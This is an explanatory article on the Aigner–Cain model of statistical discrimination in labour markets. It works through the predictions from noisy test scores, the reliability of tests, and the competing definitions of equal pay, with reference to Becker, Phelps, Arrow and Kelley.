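# The Aigner–Cain Model of Statistical Discrimination

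## The question the 1977 paper asked

The Aigner–Cain model, from labour economics, describes employers who must set pay without being able to see how able a worker is. They have a test score, which measures ability with some random error, and they know which group the worker belongs to, such as Black or white, or male or female. They use the score and the group to predict the worker's ability, and they pay what they predict. Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain set out the model in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (1977) to find out when employers who have nothing against either group end up paying one group less than another that is equally able on average.

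In economics, statistical discrimination means treating people differently by group because group membership helps predict something unobserved. Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, still lists it with prejudice as the two classical theories of discrimination.

Aigner and Cain started from a conflict between wage data and economic theory. In the United States in the 1970s, Black workers earned less than white workers and women earned less than men, and the gaps remained large after economists adjusted for differences in productive traits. Aigner and Cain estimated that Black workers earned perhaps 10 to 30 percent less than white workers with the same years of schooling. In theory, competition should eliminate a pay gap between equally productive groups. Suppose groups A and B each have an average ability of 100, and each point of ability brings a firm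 one unit of revenue. If A workers earn 100 and B workers earn 90, a firm can hire B workers and gain an average of 10 per worker. Other firms would then offer B workers 92 or 95, and the bidding would continue until their pay reached 100.

### Becker's answer: distaste

Gary Becker, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave the best-known answer in his 1955 dissertation, which became a book in 1957. As he recalled in his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (1992), economists had commonly assumed that employers look only at productivity, workers ignore whom they work beside and customers judge only the goods. Becker dropped these assumptions and gave each person a "discrimination coefficient", which measures in money the person's dislike of dealing with a group. An employer with a coefficient of 5 treats a B worker who costs 95 as if that worker cost 100. Because the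 coefficient expresses prejudice in money, economists can analyze how prejudice operates in a market.

If every employer has the same coefficient, B workers earn less by exactly that amount, and employers who hire A workers give up money to indulge their taste. *The Economic Analysis of Labor Market Discrimination* (Cain, 1984) works through what happens when tastes differ. Suppose half the employers have a coefficient of 4, the other half have a coefficient of 12, and the first half can employ every B worker. Those employers hire all the B workers at 96. The pay gap is 4, not the average coefficient of 8, because the employers with a coefficient of 12 never bid for B workers and so have no effect on the gap.

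If a single employer with a coefficient of zero enters, it pays 96 for work worth 100, undercuts everyone else's prices and expands, and investors have a strong incentive to supply the capital. The process ends when B workers earn 100. Prejudice still affects who works where, since the prejudiced employers now have all-A workforces, but it no longer affects pay. Kenneth Arrow, later a Nobel laureate, reached the same result in *Some Models of Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market* (1971), a memorandum for the RAND Corporation. In his model, employers weigh wages against the proportion of white workers in the firm, and they prefer a workforce with all or no white workers to a mixture. The model therefore predicts the segregation Arrow saw around him, but not the wage differences. Cain quotes Arrow's later verdict that Becker's theory of employers "predicts the absence of the phenomenon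 it was designed to explain".

Becker did not accept this. The argument requires that an unprejudiced firm can grow without its costs rising, which he regarded as a special case, partly because good managers may be scarce even in the long run. In his Nobel lecture he also shifted the emphasis of his theory from employers to workers and customers, whose prejudice he said matters far more in practice. Competition removes their influence, he said, only if there are enough efficient segregated firms and markets for B workers to go to. Cain had considered both groups and thought that segregation would usually remove their influence. If A workers demand extra pay to work beside B workers, it is cheapest to employ them separately. If customers dislike being served by B workers, then B workers can make cars or clothing, which customers don't choose by the colour of the factory workers. How convincing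 this is depends on how easily people change jobs and on whether the smaller group has enough skills to staff its own firms. Becker thought that minorities did not have enough of these skills.

Economists could also drop the assumption of competition. A monopolist can use its profits to indulge a taste for discrimination without being undercut by rivals. But Cain points out that a firm with a monopoly in its product market still hires in the same labour market as other firms, so it cannot pay B workers less than the going wage if other firms will pay it. Aigner and Cain called the evidence for monopoly as a lasting source of discrimination meagre. In *Economic Theory and Racial Wage Differentials*, Morgan Reynolds examined employers, workers, unions and customers and concluded that no mechanism in the economics literature was sufficient to produce a racial wage gap.

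### Some statistics

In the early 1970s several economists proposed another explanation, in which employers discriminate because they lack information about workers rather than because they dislike some of them. Guessing strangers' heights from their shoe prints is a good way to learn the few statistical terms this argument needs.

The *mean* height in a town is the ordinary average, say 170 cm. The *variance* measures how widely heights spread, and is the average of the squared distances from the mean. Its square root, the *standard deviation*, is easier to picture because it is in centimetres. Heights roughly follow a *normal distribution*, the bell-shaped curve in which most people are near the middle and few are far out. If the standard deviation is 10 cm, about two thirds of the town is between 160 and 180 cm tall, and about 95 percent is between 150 and 190 cm.

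*Correlation* measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no such relationship and 1 means each quantity determines the other exactly. Suppose that height and shoe length have a correlation of 0.8. The *conditional expectation* of height, given a shoe length, is the average height of all the people who leave prints of that length. It is the best guess from the print because it is right on average and makes the average squared error as small as possible. For a print one standard deviation longer than average, the best guess is 178 cm, slightly less than the 180 cm that is one standard deviation above average height, because some people with long feet are not unusually tall. The guess will often be wrong for the person who left the print, since the heights of people who leave prints of that length still have a standard deviation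 of 6 cm.

Also learning whether a man or a woman left the print could change the guess about height for three reasons: the two groups may have different mean heights, their heights may vary by different amounts, or shoe length may follow height less closely in one group than in the other. An employer who estimates ability from test scores is in the same position.

### Phelps and Arrow

Edmund Phelps put this idea into a three-page article in the *American Economic Review* of September 1972, under the title "The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism". For most of the article, by Aigner and Cain's account, he made three assumptions about Black and white workers in the United States:

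- The random error in test scores has the same variance for both groups.
- Ability has a greater variance among Black workers than among white workers.
- Average ability is lower among Black workers.

Phelps assumed these premises in his model, and Aigner and Cain dispute each of them at some point. Phelps linked the lower average to social disadvantage, which Aigner and Cain take to mean such things as less schooling, less training and poorer health. They hold that the two races have equal "raw-labor" abilities and see no reason to suppose that the spread of ability differs.

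The first two assumptions together make a test score more informative about a Black applicant than about a white one. Suppose two groups have the same mean ability, 100, and the same error variance, 100, but the variance of ability is 100 in one group and 400 in the other. Error and ability are independent, so their variances add. Ability then accounts for half of the variance in scores in the less varied group (100 out of 200) and four fifths in the more varied group (400 out of 500). An employer should therefore give more weight to scores from the more varied group. A score of 120 predicts an ability of 116 for a member of that group and 110 for a member of the less varied group, while a score of 80 predicts 84 and 90 respectively.

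Phelps therefore concluded that employers will rate a Black applicant above a white applicant with the same score if that score is high enough, but will favour the white applicant at low scores. A lower average for Black workers raises the score at which the preference switches. In another version, he kept the difference in averages but made all the variances equal, so employers rate the Black applicant lower at every score. He mentioned the reverse possibility, that scores are less informative about Black applicants, only as a "further case", but Aigner and Cain made it their main one.

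Employers in the model know the average ability of each group correctly and are uncertain only about the ability of each individual worker. Some economists had read the theory as one of mistaken stereotypes, but Aigner and Cain called that reading "without foundation". An employer who overrates A workers overpays them and loses business to employers who judge better. They argued that error explains lasting discrimination even less well than prejudice does, since a prejudiced employer at least gets some satisfaction for the money.

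Arrow's theory of imperfect information came slightly earlier than Phelps's and works differently. *The Theory of Discrimination* circulated as a Princeton working paper from October 1971, and a revised version appeared in a conference volume, *Discrimination in labor markets*, edited by Orley Ashenfelter and Albert Rees. In Arrow's account, employers' beliefs affect workers' skills. Suppose employers believe that few B workers have the skills for a good job, and so rarely offer them one. B workers then gain less from training than A workers do, so fewer of them train, and the employers' experience confirms their belief. Coate and Loury later developed the idea in *Will Affirmative Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes*, and in their model the belief can be self-fulfilling even when the groups are initially identical. A policy that opens jobs to B workers then helps change the belief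 only if B workers respond by becoming more productive.

In Phelps's model, a worker's ability is fixed before the employer sees the score, and the employer's beliefs cannot change it. Phelps's and Arrow's theories are nevertheless often given the same name. Becker's Nobel lecture credits both men with the idea that beliefs can fulfil themselves, although the model that Aigner and Cain attribute to Phelps does not include this effect. Like Phelps, Aigner and Cain took the skills that workers bring to the labour market as given, and they mentioned self-fulfilling prophecies only in a list of further considerations on their last page.

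### From discussion paper to article

Aigner and Cain released a first version of their argument, which started from Phelps's model, in October 1974 as a discussion paper of Wisconsin's Institute for Research on Poverty. In *A Statistical Theory of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (1974), they described Phelps's article as limited in scope and "even misleading regarding the meaning of discrimination", but their main purpose was to offer alternative models, which they presented as simpler than his and closer to the facts. Arthur Goldberger and other colleagues commented on the paper, and Aigner and Cain acknowledged Goldberger's "pervasive contribution". The version published in the *Industrial and Labor Relations Review* in January 1977 changed "theory" in the title to "theories". It groups Phelps with Arrow, John McCall, Melvin Reder and Michael Spence, and adds a discussion of Spence's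 theory that workers acquire schooling partly to signal their ability.

The 1977 paper had a softer tone towards Phelps than the 1974 paper, but it expressed more doubt about the whole approach. The 1974 paper ended by offering its models as an explanation of a "plausible but limited aspect" of the labour market. The 1977 abstract stated that statistical theories are unlikely to be an important explanation of labour market discrimination, at least under the usual assumptions of competition and profit-seeking.

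Aigner and Cain's main criticism of Phelps is that his model contains no economic discrimination. They say that a group suffers discrimination when its average pay is out of proportion to its average productivity, a definition that not everyone shares. In the earlier example of two groups with the same mean ability and different variances, members of the more varied group earn more than others at high scores and less at low scores, but both groups earn 100 on average. If instead one group is less able on average, its lower pay matches its lower output, and Aigner and Cain locate the injustice earlier, in schooling and other chances to acquire skill. They found it "disconcerting" that Phelps had assumed unequal ability when he needed to explain unequal pay for equal ability.

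Aigner and Cain then built two models that produce a pay gap between Black and white workers. Both assume that tests are less reliable for Black workers. In one, employers dislike uncertainty and pay less where ability is harder to predict. In the other, workers must reach a minimum score to be hired. Aigner and Cain were "reluctant" to claim much for either model. They thought a gap of 10 to 30 percent was too large to be explained by employers' dislike of uncertainty. The first model also implies, unless the penalty for uncertainty is very large, that Black workers with low scores earn more than white workers with the same scores, and they knew of no data showing this. Their view of the gap's size was a judgement, and they acknowledged that they had made no thorough attempt to test the model.

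## Predicting ability from a noisy test score

Aigner and Cain connect what the employer sees to what the employer wants to know with a single equation:

y = q + u

Here q is a worker's ability, y is the test score, and u is random error, caused by things like a lucky guess or a bad night's sleep. If the same worker could take endless versions of the test, the scores would scatter around an average, and u would be the difference between any one score and that average.

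Aigner and Cain assume that ability in a group is normally distributed with mean α and variance Var(q). The error in the test score is also normally distributed, with mean zero and a variance, Var(u), that is the same for every worker in the group. The error is independent of ability, so able workers are no more likely than others to get a lucky or unlucky score.

In this example, groups A and B both have an average ability of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, so the variance of ability is 100. The test error has a variance of 25 in group A (a standard deviation of 5) and 100 in group B (a standard deviation of 10). The numbers are arbitrary, and the larger error in group B is an assumption, not a finding about any real group.

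### Reliability

The variances of ability and error add up to a variance of scores of 125 in group A and 200 in group B, so B's scores spread more widely although the two groups' abilities do not. Reliability is the share of the variance of scores that comes from ability:

γ = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(u))

This gives 100/125 = 0.8 for group A and 100/200 = 0.5 for group B.

Reliability is also the square of the correlation between score and ability. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their distances from their means, and their correlation is the covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. The error in the score is unrelated to ability, so score and ability move together only through the ability part, and Cov(q, y) = Var(q). The squared correlation is then Var(q)² / (Var(q) × Var(y)), which simplifies to Var(q)/Var(y), or γ. In the example, the correlation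 is about 0.89 for A and 0.71 for B. Test theorists start from the squared correlation. Lewis (2018), in *An Introduction to Classical Test Theory and Reliability*, defines reliability this way and derives the ratio of variances from it.

### From the score to a prediction

A weighted sum of independent normal quantities is itself normal. Ability and score are both built from q and u, so any weighted sum of the two is also normal, which makes the pair *bivariate normal*. In general, two quantities with zero correlation can still be related in some curved way, but if they are bivariate normal, zero correlation means they are independent.

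Now try to predict ability with a straight line that passes through the average score and the average ability: α + b(y − α), with the slope b still to be found. For each worker the line misses by e = q − α − b(y − α). The covariance of this miss with the score is Var(q) − b × Var(y), which is zero if b = Var(q)/Var(y), and that ratio is γ. With this slope the miss is uncorrelated with the score and therefore, by bivariate normality, independent of it. Since the misses average zero over the whole group, they must also average zero among workers with any particular score. The line then gives exactly the average ability of the workers who share a score:

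q̂ = α + γ(y − α) = (1 − γ)α + γy

Aigner and Cain use the second form, which splits the prediction into a group effect, (1 − γ)α, and an individual effect, γy.

The uncertainty that remains comes out of the same step. A worker's distance from the group mean is the predicted part, γ(y − α), plus the independent miss e, so the variance of ability is the sum of their variances. The predicted part has variance γ²Var(y), which equals γVar(q) because γVar(y) = Var(q). What is left over is the variance of ability among workers with the same score, written Var(q|y):

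Var(q|y) = Var(q)(1 − γ)

It is the same at every score, since e does not depend on the score.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the error | 25 | 100 |
| Variance of scores | 125 | 200 |
| Reliability | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Predicted ability at a score of 80 | 84 | 90 |
| Predicted ability at a score of 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Predicted ability at a score of 120 | 116 | 110 |
| Remaining variance of ability at any score | 20 | 50 |
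| Variance of the predictions | 80 | 50 |

A B worker's score of 120 predicts an ability below 120 because high scorers are more often lucky than unlucky. A worker could score 120 with an ability of 120 and no luck either way, or with an ability of 110 and 10 points of good luck. An ability of 120 is two standard deviations above the mean. An ability of 110 and 10 points of good luck are each only one standard deviation above their means, and this combination occurs about 2.7 times as often as the first. Low scorers are more often unlucky than lucky, so a score of 80 predicts an ability of 90. Luck affects group A's scores less, so the employer corrects them less.

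The predictions are averages, and individual workers' abilities vary around them. Among workers who score 120, about 95 percent of A workers have an ability between 107 and 125, while the same share of B workers fall between 96 and 124. About one in thirteen of these B workers has below-average ability, compared with fewer than one in five thousand of the A workers.

Aigner and Cain warn against treating reliability as a measure of how precisely the employer knows a worker's ability. The remaining variance also equals Var(q)Var(u)/(Var(q) + Var(u)), which rises with both variances, whereas reliability rises with Var(q) and falls with Var(u). In the earlier example of Phelps's assumptions, where the groups differ in the variance of ability instead of the variance of error, the reliabilities are also 0.8 and 0.5, but the remaining variance is 80 in the group with the *more* reliable test and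 50 in the other. A less reliable test is guaranteed to leave the employer less certain only if the variance of ability is the same in both groups, as in A and B.

The last row of the table, γVar(q), is the variance of the predictions. Scores vary more than ability because they include the error, and predictions vary less than ability because they leave out whatever the employer cannot see. In group B, the variance is 200 for scores, 100 for ability and 50 for predictions. If a test had a reliability of zero, every worker's prediction would be the group mean, and with a reliability of 1 each prediction would equal the score. About two thirds of A workers get a prediction between 91 and 109, and about two thirds of B workers get one between 93 and 107. The average prediction is 100 in both groups, but fewer B workers have a prediction far above or below it, which affects who passes a high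 cutoff.

### Kelley's formula

The American psychologist Truman Kelley published the prediction formula in *Interpretation of Educational Measurements* (1927), half a century before the 1977 paper, for teachers who had to sort pupils into classes by test score. He gave the example of a pupil, Mary Doe, who scores 90 on a reading test with a reliability of 0.75, in a grade whose average is 66. Her estimated true score is 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 66 = 84. Kelley called this movement towards the mean the "principle of regression" and credited Francis Galton with discovering it.

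The formula made teachers' estimates more accurate. When Kelley used Mary's raw score as his estimate, the probable error (the error size exceeded half the time) was 5.4 points, and with the formula it fell to 4.6. In the notation used here, an employer who takes the raw score at face value has an error variance of Var(u), and one who uses the formula has γVar(u). The formula therefore cuts the variance from 25 to 20 for group A and from 100 to 50 for group B, whose test is less reliable. Kelley also graded tests by how far a teacher could trust them to place a single child. He rated a test with a reliability of 0.5, used with the formula, "very poor" but about as good as a careful teacher's judgement. Group B's test has a reliability of 0.5.

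Kelley applied his formula to pupils in a single school grade, so it moved all their scores towards the same average and left their order unchanged. Employers in the Aigner–Cain model use a separate line for each group, which can change the order. A B worker who scores 125 gets a lower prediction (112.5) than an A worker who scores 118 (114.4).

This is one reason some test theorists are wary of the formula. Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, points out that a person has, in theory, as many estimates as subgroups they belong to. A B worker can also be grouped by education, hometown or age, and each group has its own mean and reliability. The formula applies to these groups just as it does to race or sex. An employer who wanted only accuracy would use every characteristic that improved the prediction. The limit of two groups is an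 assumption of Aigner and Cain's model.

Brennan's other complaint concerns the individual. B workers with an ability of 120 score 120 on average, but their average prediction is 110. If one of them took the test on many different days and the employer made a fresh prediction from each day's score alone, the predictions would be 10 points too low on average. Yet among B workers who *score* 120, the average prediction and the average ability are both 110. The two results differ because the first groups workers by ability and the second groups them by score. The second matters for profit because the employer can only sort people by score.

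Economists still use the formula. *Degrees of Devaluation* (2026), on college expansion in India, models employers as paying graduates a weighted average of their group's mean and an individual signal, with more weight on the group mean when the signal is noisier. In *Empirical Bayes Methods*, Walters applies the same weights to estimates of "value added", where the noise comes from small samples instead of an exam.

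### Constant bias and random error

Suppose the test is biased against group B and takes 10 points off every B worker's score, perhaps because some questions use words that are more common in group A. The average B score is then 90, while average ability is still 100. An employer who knows this can add 10 to each B score and have the same information that an unbiased test would have given. The variances do not change, so neither do the reliability, the predictions or the remaining uncertainty. Aigner and Cain therefore call this kind of bias "inconsequential".

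Random error is different because the employer cannot add it back. The employer may know that the errors in group B have a standard deviation of 10, but not whether this worker's error was +12 or −7. Only more information about the worker would help the employer estimate that error.

The argument depends on the employer knowing about the bias and being free to treat B scores differently. An employer who didn't know about the bias and applied the formula to B workers' raw scores would predict their ability 5 points too low, at least until B workers turned out to do better than predicted. Under a group-blind rule, which ignores group membership, an employer can't add the 10 points to B scores alone.

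The argument does not extend to every systematic fault either. Suppose that for group B the test registers only half of each difference in ability, so that a worker 10 points above average scores only 5 points above average before error. An employer who knows this can double the distance of each B score from the average, but that also doubles the error. An error variance of 25 becomes 100, and the reliability is 0.5 instead of 0.8. A test can therefore have group B's lower reliability without any extra random error, because its scores respond less to differences in B workers' ability.

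### If ability or error is not normal

Lewis writes that the assumptions of normality and constant error variance "certainly do not hold, except for simulated data", but that formulas derived from them are useful in many settings. Their usefulness here depends on which result an argument relies on.

Some of this holds for any distribution. The average ability of the workers who share a score is still the prediction with the smallest average squared error. These predictions average to the group mean, as Onuchic shows for pay equal to expected productivity, so the result about average pay does not require a normal distribution. The formula for q̂ is still the best straight-line prediction, as Walters notes of the same weights, with an average squared error of Var(q)(1 − γ). An employer who can find the best curve will predict at least as accurately.

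If ability is not normally distributed, the best prediction may not be a straight line, and the uncertainty may vary with the score. Suppose half the workers in group B have an ability of 90 and half have an ability of 110. The mean is still 100 and the standard deviation is still 10. With the same normal error, the reliability is still 0.5, and the formula predicts an ability of 110 for a score of 120, close to the true average of 109.6. For a score of 140 it predicts 120, although nobody in the group has an ability above 110. The formula also gives a remaining variance of 50 at every score, but the true figure is 100 at a score of 100, where the two kinds of worker are equally likely, and only 7 at a score of 120.

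The best prediction of ability from a test score is a straight line only under special conditions. Akyol, Viswanatha and Rose (2011), in *On Conditions for Linearity of Optimal Estimation*, studied the same equation in engineering, with signal in place of ability and noise in place of error. They proved that if the reliability is 0.5, the best prediction is a straight line only if signal and noise have identical distributions. Conversely, if ability and error vary in exactly the same way, nothing distinguishes the two parts of a score, so on average each accounts for half of the score's distance from the mean. They also proved that if the noise is scaled up or down, the best prediction can be a straight line at two different reliabilities only if signal and noise are both normal. Groups A and B have the same distribution of abilities and the same kind of error in different amounts, so the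 best predictions for both groups are exactly straight lines only if ability and error are normal.

A small departure from normality does not necessarily matter much. In a numerical example by Akyol and colleagues, with normal ability and error spread evenly over a fixed range, the best prediction was practically a straight line at a reliability of about 0.91 but far from one at about 0.09. Conversely, *Multivariate Priors and the Linearity of Optimal Bayesian Estimators under Gaussian Noise* (2024) reports that, with normal error, the best prediction is nearly straight only if ability is nearly normal.

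Rescaling the scores into a bell curve does not easily fix the problem. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a reference work on testing, warns that a nonlinear change of scale can lead to markedly different results for reliability and measurement error. The formula is probably safe enough near the middle of the distribution. It is least trustworthy at extreme scores, where selective employers and colleges make many of their decisions, and for arguments that need the remaining uncertainty to be constant, such as Aigner and Cain's risk discount. They say they chose a constant variance for convenience.

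### If error depends on ability

Error variance is not constant on ordinary tests. On a test of 50 questions marked right or wrong, it is 12.5 for someone who knows half the material and 4.5 for someone who knows 90 percent of it, because the second person has fewer questions left to get wrong by accident. The average error is still zero at each level of ability, so error and ability remain uncorrelated, and the formula still gives the best straight-line prediction if it uses the average error variance. The uncertainty that remains about ability again varies with the score.

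A correlation between error and ability causes a bigger problem. Suppose that more able workers also buy more coaching, which raises scores without raising ability. Scores then rise with ability faster than one for one, and the right slope for predicting ability, Cov(q, y)/Var(y), no longer equals the share of the variance in scores that comes from ability. An employer could still find the right slope by comparing past workers' scores with their later performance, but not by taking the reliability from the test's manual.

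### One score or several

Aigner and Cain assume a single score for simplicity, though they grant that employers would use several measures in practice. *Statistical discrimination and statistical informativeness* (Escudé, Onuchic, Sinander and colleagues, 2022) uses a more general setting in which the signal can combine test scores, a CV and a reference letter.

Under the normal model, the formula for a single score also works for several measures if their errors are independent. The employer can combine the measures into one weighted score, with more weight on the more accurate ones, and apply the formula to that. But the best weights may differ by group. If interviews are noisier for B workers and written tests are not, the employer should give the written test more weight for B workers than for A workers. Using the same weights for everyone would then make the combined score less reliable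 for B workers than it could be.

A harder question is why the test should stay unreliable for group B if employers can use several scores. Lewis gives the Spearman–Brown formula for the combined reliability of k equally good versions of a test: kγ/(1 + (k − 1)γ). Two tests with a reliability of 0.5 have a combined reliability of 0.67, and four have 0.8. An employer who gave B workers four tests would know as much about them as about A workers after one. On this view, the gap in reliability depends on the cost of testing, and a firm could close it if doing so were profitable.

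The formula holds only if the errors on each version of the test are independent. Suppose that 60 of the 100 points of error variance in group B come from a source that affects every version, such as a worker's unfamiliarity with the style of the questions. Averaging four tests cuts the other 40 points to 10 but leaves the 60, so the reliability rises only to 0.59. Reducing those 60 points requires a different kind of evidence.

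### What the employer has to know

To use the formula, an employer needs each group's mean ability and the test's reliability for that group. Aigner and Cain assume that employers know both, and even accurate beliefs about the group means are a lot to assume.

The reliability of a test can be estimated without observing ability. If the same people take two equally good versions of the test, their two scores have only ability in common, so the correlation between the two sets of scores is the reliability. Kelley did this with 36 sixth-grade pupils and two forms of a reading test. He found a correlation of 0.75 with a probable error of 0.048, so there was a roughly even chance that the true figure lay outside the range from 0.70 to 0.80. An employer who has seen only a few dozen members of a group therefore has only a rough idea of how reliable the test is for that group.

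Comparing two versions of a test shows how consistently it measures something, but that may not be what the employer pays for. Scores on two versions of a typing test may agree almost perfectly and still be poor predictors of who will be a good secretary. Aigner and Cain's q is productivity, so the error in their model must also include the gap between what the test measures and what the job requires. A reliability calculated from two versions of a test is therefore likely to be too high for their model. They suggest that employers can instead evaluate workers' performance afterwards and compare it with the scores.

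A test's reliability also depends on the population in which it is measured, and Lewis cautions against applying a reliability from one population to another with a different spread of scores. The test with an error variance of 25 has a reliability of 0.8 in group A as a whole. Among applicants for a specialised job, who have already been through years of selection, the variance of ability might be only 25, and the same test would then have a reliability of 0.5 even though its errors would be no larger. If scores predict performance less well in one real group than in another, the cause may therefore be larger errors or a narrower range of ability, and the correlation alone is not enough to tell which.

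## Equal pay for equal scores, equal predictions or equal ability

When employers pay predicted ability, an A worker who scores 120 earns 116 and a B worker who scores 120 earns 110. Whether that is unequal treatment depends on which workers one compares. There are three standards to choose from:

- Same score: two workers with the same test score earn the same, whatever their group.
- Same prediction: two workers with the same predicted ability earn the same, whatever their group.
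- Same ability: at every level of true ability, A workers and B workers earn the same on average.

The same-ability standard can only concern averages, because luck on the test gives equally able workers different pay even within one group.

Paying predicted ability meets the same-prediction standard by construction. It breaks the same-score standard, as the wages of 116 and 110 show, and the same-ability standard, as the derivation below shows. If an employer instead pays each worker's test score, workers with the same score earn the same. Workers with the same ability also earn the same on average, because test errors average zero in both groups, so workers with an ability of 110 score 110 on average. But paying the score breaks the same-prediction standard, because an A worker who scores 120 and a B worker who scores 132 both have a predicted ability of 116 and earn 120 and 132 respectively.

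| Pay rule | Same score | Same prediction | Same ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the predicted ability | Broken | Met | Broken |
| Pay the score | Met | Broken | Met |
| Pay the score, on a test that takes 10 points off every B score | Met | Broken | Broken |
| Pay everyone 100 | Met | Met | Met |

Competition would undo every rule in the table except the first. An employer who pays workers their score gives 80 to B workers who score 80, although their average ability is 90. A rival can hire them at 85 and still profit, leaving the first employer with the high scorers, who earn more than they produce. An employer who pays everyone 100 loses the high scorers instead.

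Flat pay is nearly the only way to meet the same-score and same-prediction standards together. If an A worker scores 120, a B worker who scores 120 must earn the same, and that B worker's predicted ability is 110. An A worker who scores 112.5 also has a predicted ability of 110, so that worker must earn the same too. So must a B worker who scores 112.5, whose predicted ability is 106.25. Repeating these steps brings the scores and predictions closer to the average of 100. The worker who scored 120 must therefore earn the same as an average worker, unless pay changes abruptly at the average.

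### What equally able workers earn

Equation 6 of the 1977 paper gives the average pay of workers with a particular true ability. To derive it, replace the score in the prediction formula with its two parts, ability and error:

q̂ = (1 − γ)α + γy = (1 − γ)α + γq + γu

Then average over all the workers in a group who have ability q. They share the same α and the same q, and their errors average zero because error is independent of ability. The last term drops out, which leaves

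E(q̂|q) = (1 − γ)α + γq

where E(q̂|q) means the average of q̂ among workers with ability q. For workers with an ability of 110, the average is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 110 = 108 in group A and 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 110 = 105 in group B.

Brennan's complaint about predictions for able individuals is this equation at an ability of 120, where B workers' predictions average 110.

Subtracting q from the prediction shows how far one worker's pay departs from that worker's ability:

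q̂ − q = −(1 − γ)(q − α) + γu

For workers with an ability of 110, pay minus ability is −2 + 0.8u in group A and −5 + 0.5u in group B. The u term is luck, and the −2 and −5 come from the weight the employer puts on the group mean. Luck gives these workers' pay a standard deviation of 4 in group A and 5 in group B. About 16 percent of those in group B therefore earn less than 100, compared with about 2 percent of those in group A.

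The advantage reverses below the mean. Workers with an ability of 90 earn 92 on average in group A and 95 in group B. The gap at any ability is 0.3 times the distance from the mean of 100, so gains and losses cancel over the whole group.

### Individual and group discrimination

Aigner and Cain use this cancelling to separate two kinds of discrimination. Individual discrimination exists when workers of equal ability within a group earn different amounts, and they call it inevitable as long as test scores contain errors. Two B workers who score 120 both earn 110, though one may have an ability of 117 and the other 103. They accept that one could fairly call the abler worker a victim of discrimination and the other a recipient of preferential treatment. They expect the problem to shrink after hiring, as employers watch people work.

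Group discrimination, meaning average pay out of proportion to average productivity, does not follow from individual discrimination. Aigner and Cain give the example of employers who offer all college graduates one wage, equal to the graduates' average productivity, and all high-school graduates a lower wage. Some people in each group earn more than they produce and others less, but nobody would conclude that employers discriminate against either group.

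In their 1974 draft, Aigner and Cain also distinguished discrimination in employers' behavior from discrimination in the results. By the first criterion, an employer discriminates by not paying workers their expected output. By the second, discrimination exists when a group's total pay is out of proportion to its total output. In their model with a minimum score for hiring, there is discrimination by the second criterion but not by the first.

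The draft listed equal pay for equal true ability as a further criterion and noted that Aigner and Cain's models generally fail it. They classed that failure as individual discrimination, a label that fits pay differences due to luck better than systematic differences between groups. A B worker with an ability of 110 earns 3 less on average than an equally able A worker, entirely because employers treat the two groups' scores differently. Cain later granted that a definition based on averages can look weak ethically or legally, since many individual cases of discrimination can balance out to none on average.

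### The case against comparing scores

Aigner and Cain infer from Phelps's argument that he treats different pay for the same score as discrimination. They reject this standard because an employer values a score only as evidence of productivity. They add that even a law requiring equal pay for equal scores would not improve the overall position of Black workers if Black and white workers have the same average ability.

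In the running example, suppose an employer must use one pay line for everyone and hires equal numbers from groups A and B. The line that predicts best has a slope of about 0.62, so a score of 120 earns about 112 and a score of 80 earns about 88. B workers who score 120 gain 2, those who score 80 lose 2, and the average B worker still earns 100. In Phelps's case, where the test is more informative about Black workers, low-scoring Black workers would gain and high-scoring ones would lose.

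Aigner and Cain also consider the case where group A is more able on average and the test is equally reliable for both groups. A workers would then produce more, on average, than B workers with the same score, so equal pay for equal scores would discriminate against group A.

These arguments count against the same-score standard as a measure of economic discrimination, but the standard has other merits. Workers can check whether an employer meets it, because they can see scores but not true ability or the statistics behind an employer's prediction. It also suits anyone who thinks race or sex should not be used to set pay at all. The US Congress moved in this direction in 1991, when it banned ranking each job candidate only against others of the same ethnic group, as Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) recount in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*.

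### Judging people by group averages

Several economists objected to something broader than unequal pay for equal scores. Aigner and Cain take issue with four of them in a footnote. Francine Blau and Carol Jusenius, in a discussion of sex discrimination, held that employers discriminate if they treat each member of a group as having the group's average characteristics, even if they have the averages right. Michael Piore used the term statistical discrimination for employers who reject candidates because they lack traits that tend to go with good performance. Lester Thurow used it for any case in which someone judges an individual by a group's average characteristics instead of the individual's own.

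Aigner and Cain reply that Piore's employer merely lacks perfect knowledge, "like the rest of us". They ask Thurow whether a test score is a person's own characteristic or whether it, too, places the person in a group, everyone with that score. A prediction based on a score of 120 is the average ability of the people who scored 120. If employers had to know every relevant characteristic of every applicant to avoid discriminating, all of them would discriminate.

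Cain discussed Thurow's example of employers who pay for training and want trainees to stay. Men at the time were more likely than women to work full time throughout their lives, and an employer could not tell which women would. Thurow argued that a woman who would work all her life was "being treated unfairly", and that women as a group suffered discrimination. Cain agreed about the individual woman, but argued that the errors tend to cancel across the group, because women who will soon leave earn more than they would if the employer could foresee it. He thought most analysts would no longer find the case for group discrimination plausible if "women" were replaced with "persons with less than a college education". He cautioned, however, that if women work less partly because employers discriminate against them, their lower rate of work cannot be an innocent explanation of their lower pay.

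Cain's reply answers Thurow's claim about women as a group, but not Blau and Jusenius, who had already granted that the averages may be correct. Overpaying a woman who leaves after a year does not help one who stays for forty. If each person has a claim to be judged on her own merits, an accurate group average explains why the employer underpays the woman who stays, but does not justify it. The comparison with education is not decisive either, because people have some control over their schooling but none over their race or sex, and a history of exclusion gives judgments based on race or sex a different weight.

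Under a literal reading of Thurow's definition, using age, experience or test scores is discrimination, just as using race or sex is, so the objectors need to specify which characteristics employers may use. In the model, their objection also applies more strongly when scores are less reliable. Blau and Jusenius describe an employer who ignores individual differences, but this happens only when reliability is zero and every worker earns the group mean. At the reliabilities in the example, the group mean has a weight of 0.5 in a B worker's pay and 0.2 in an A worker's.

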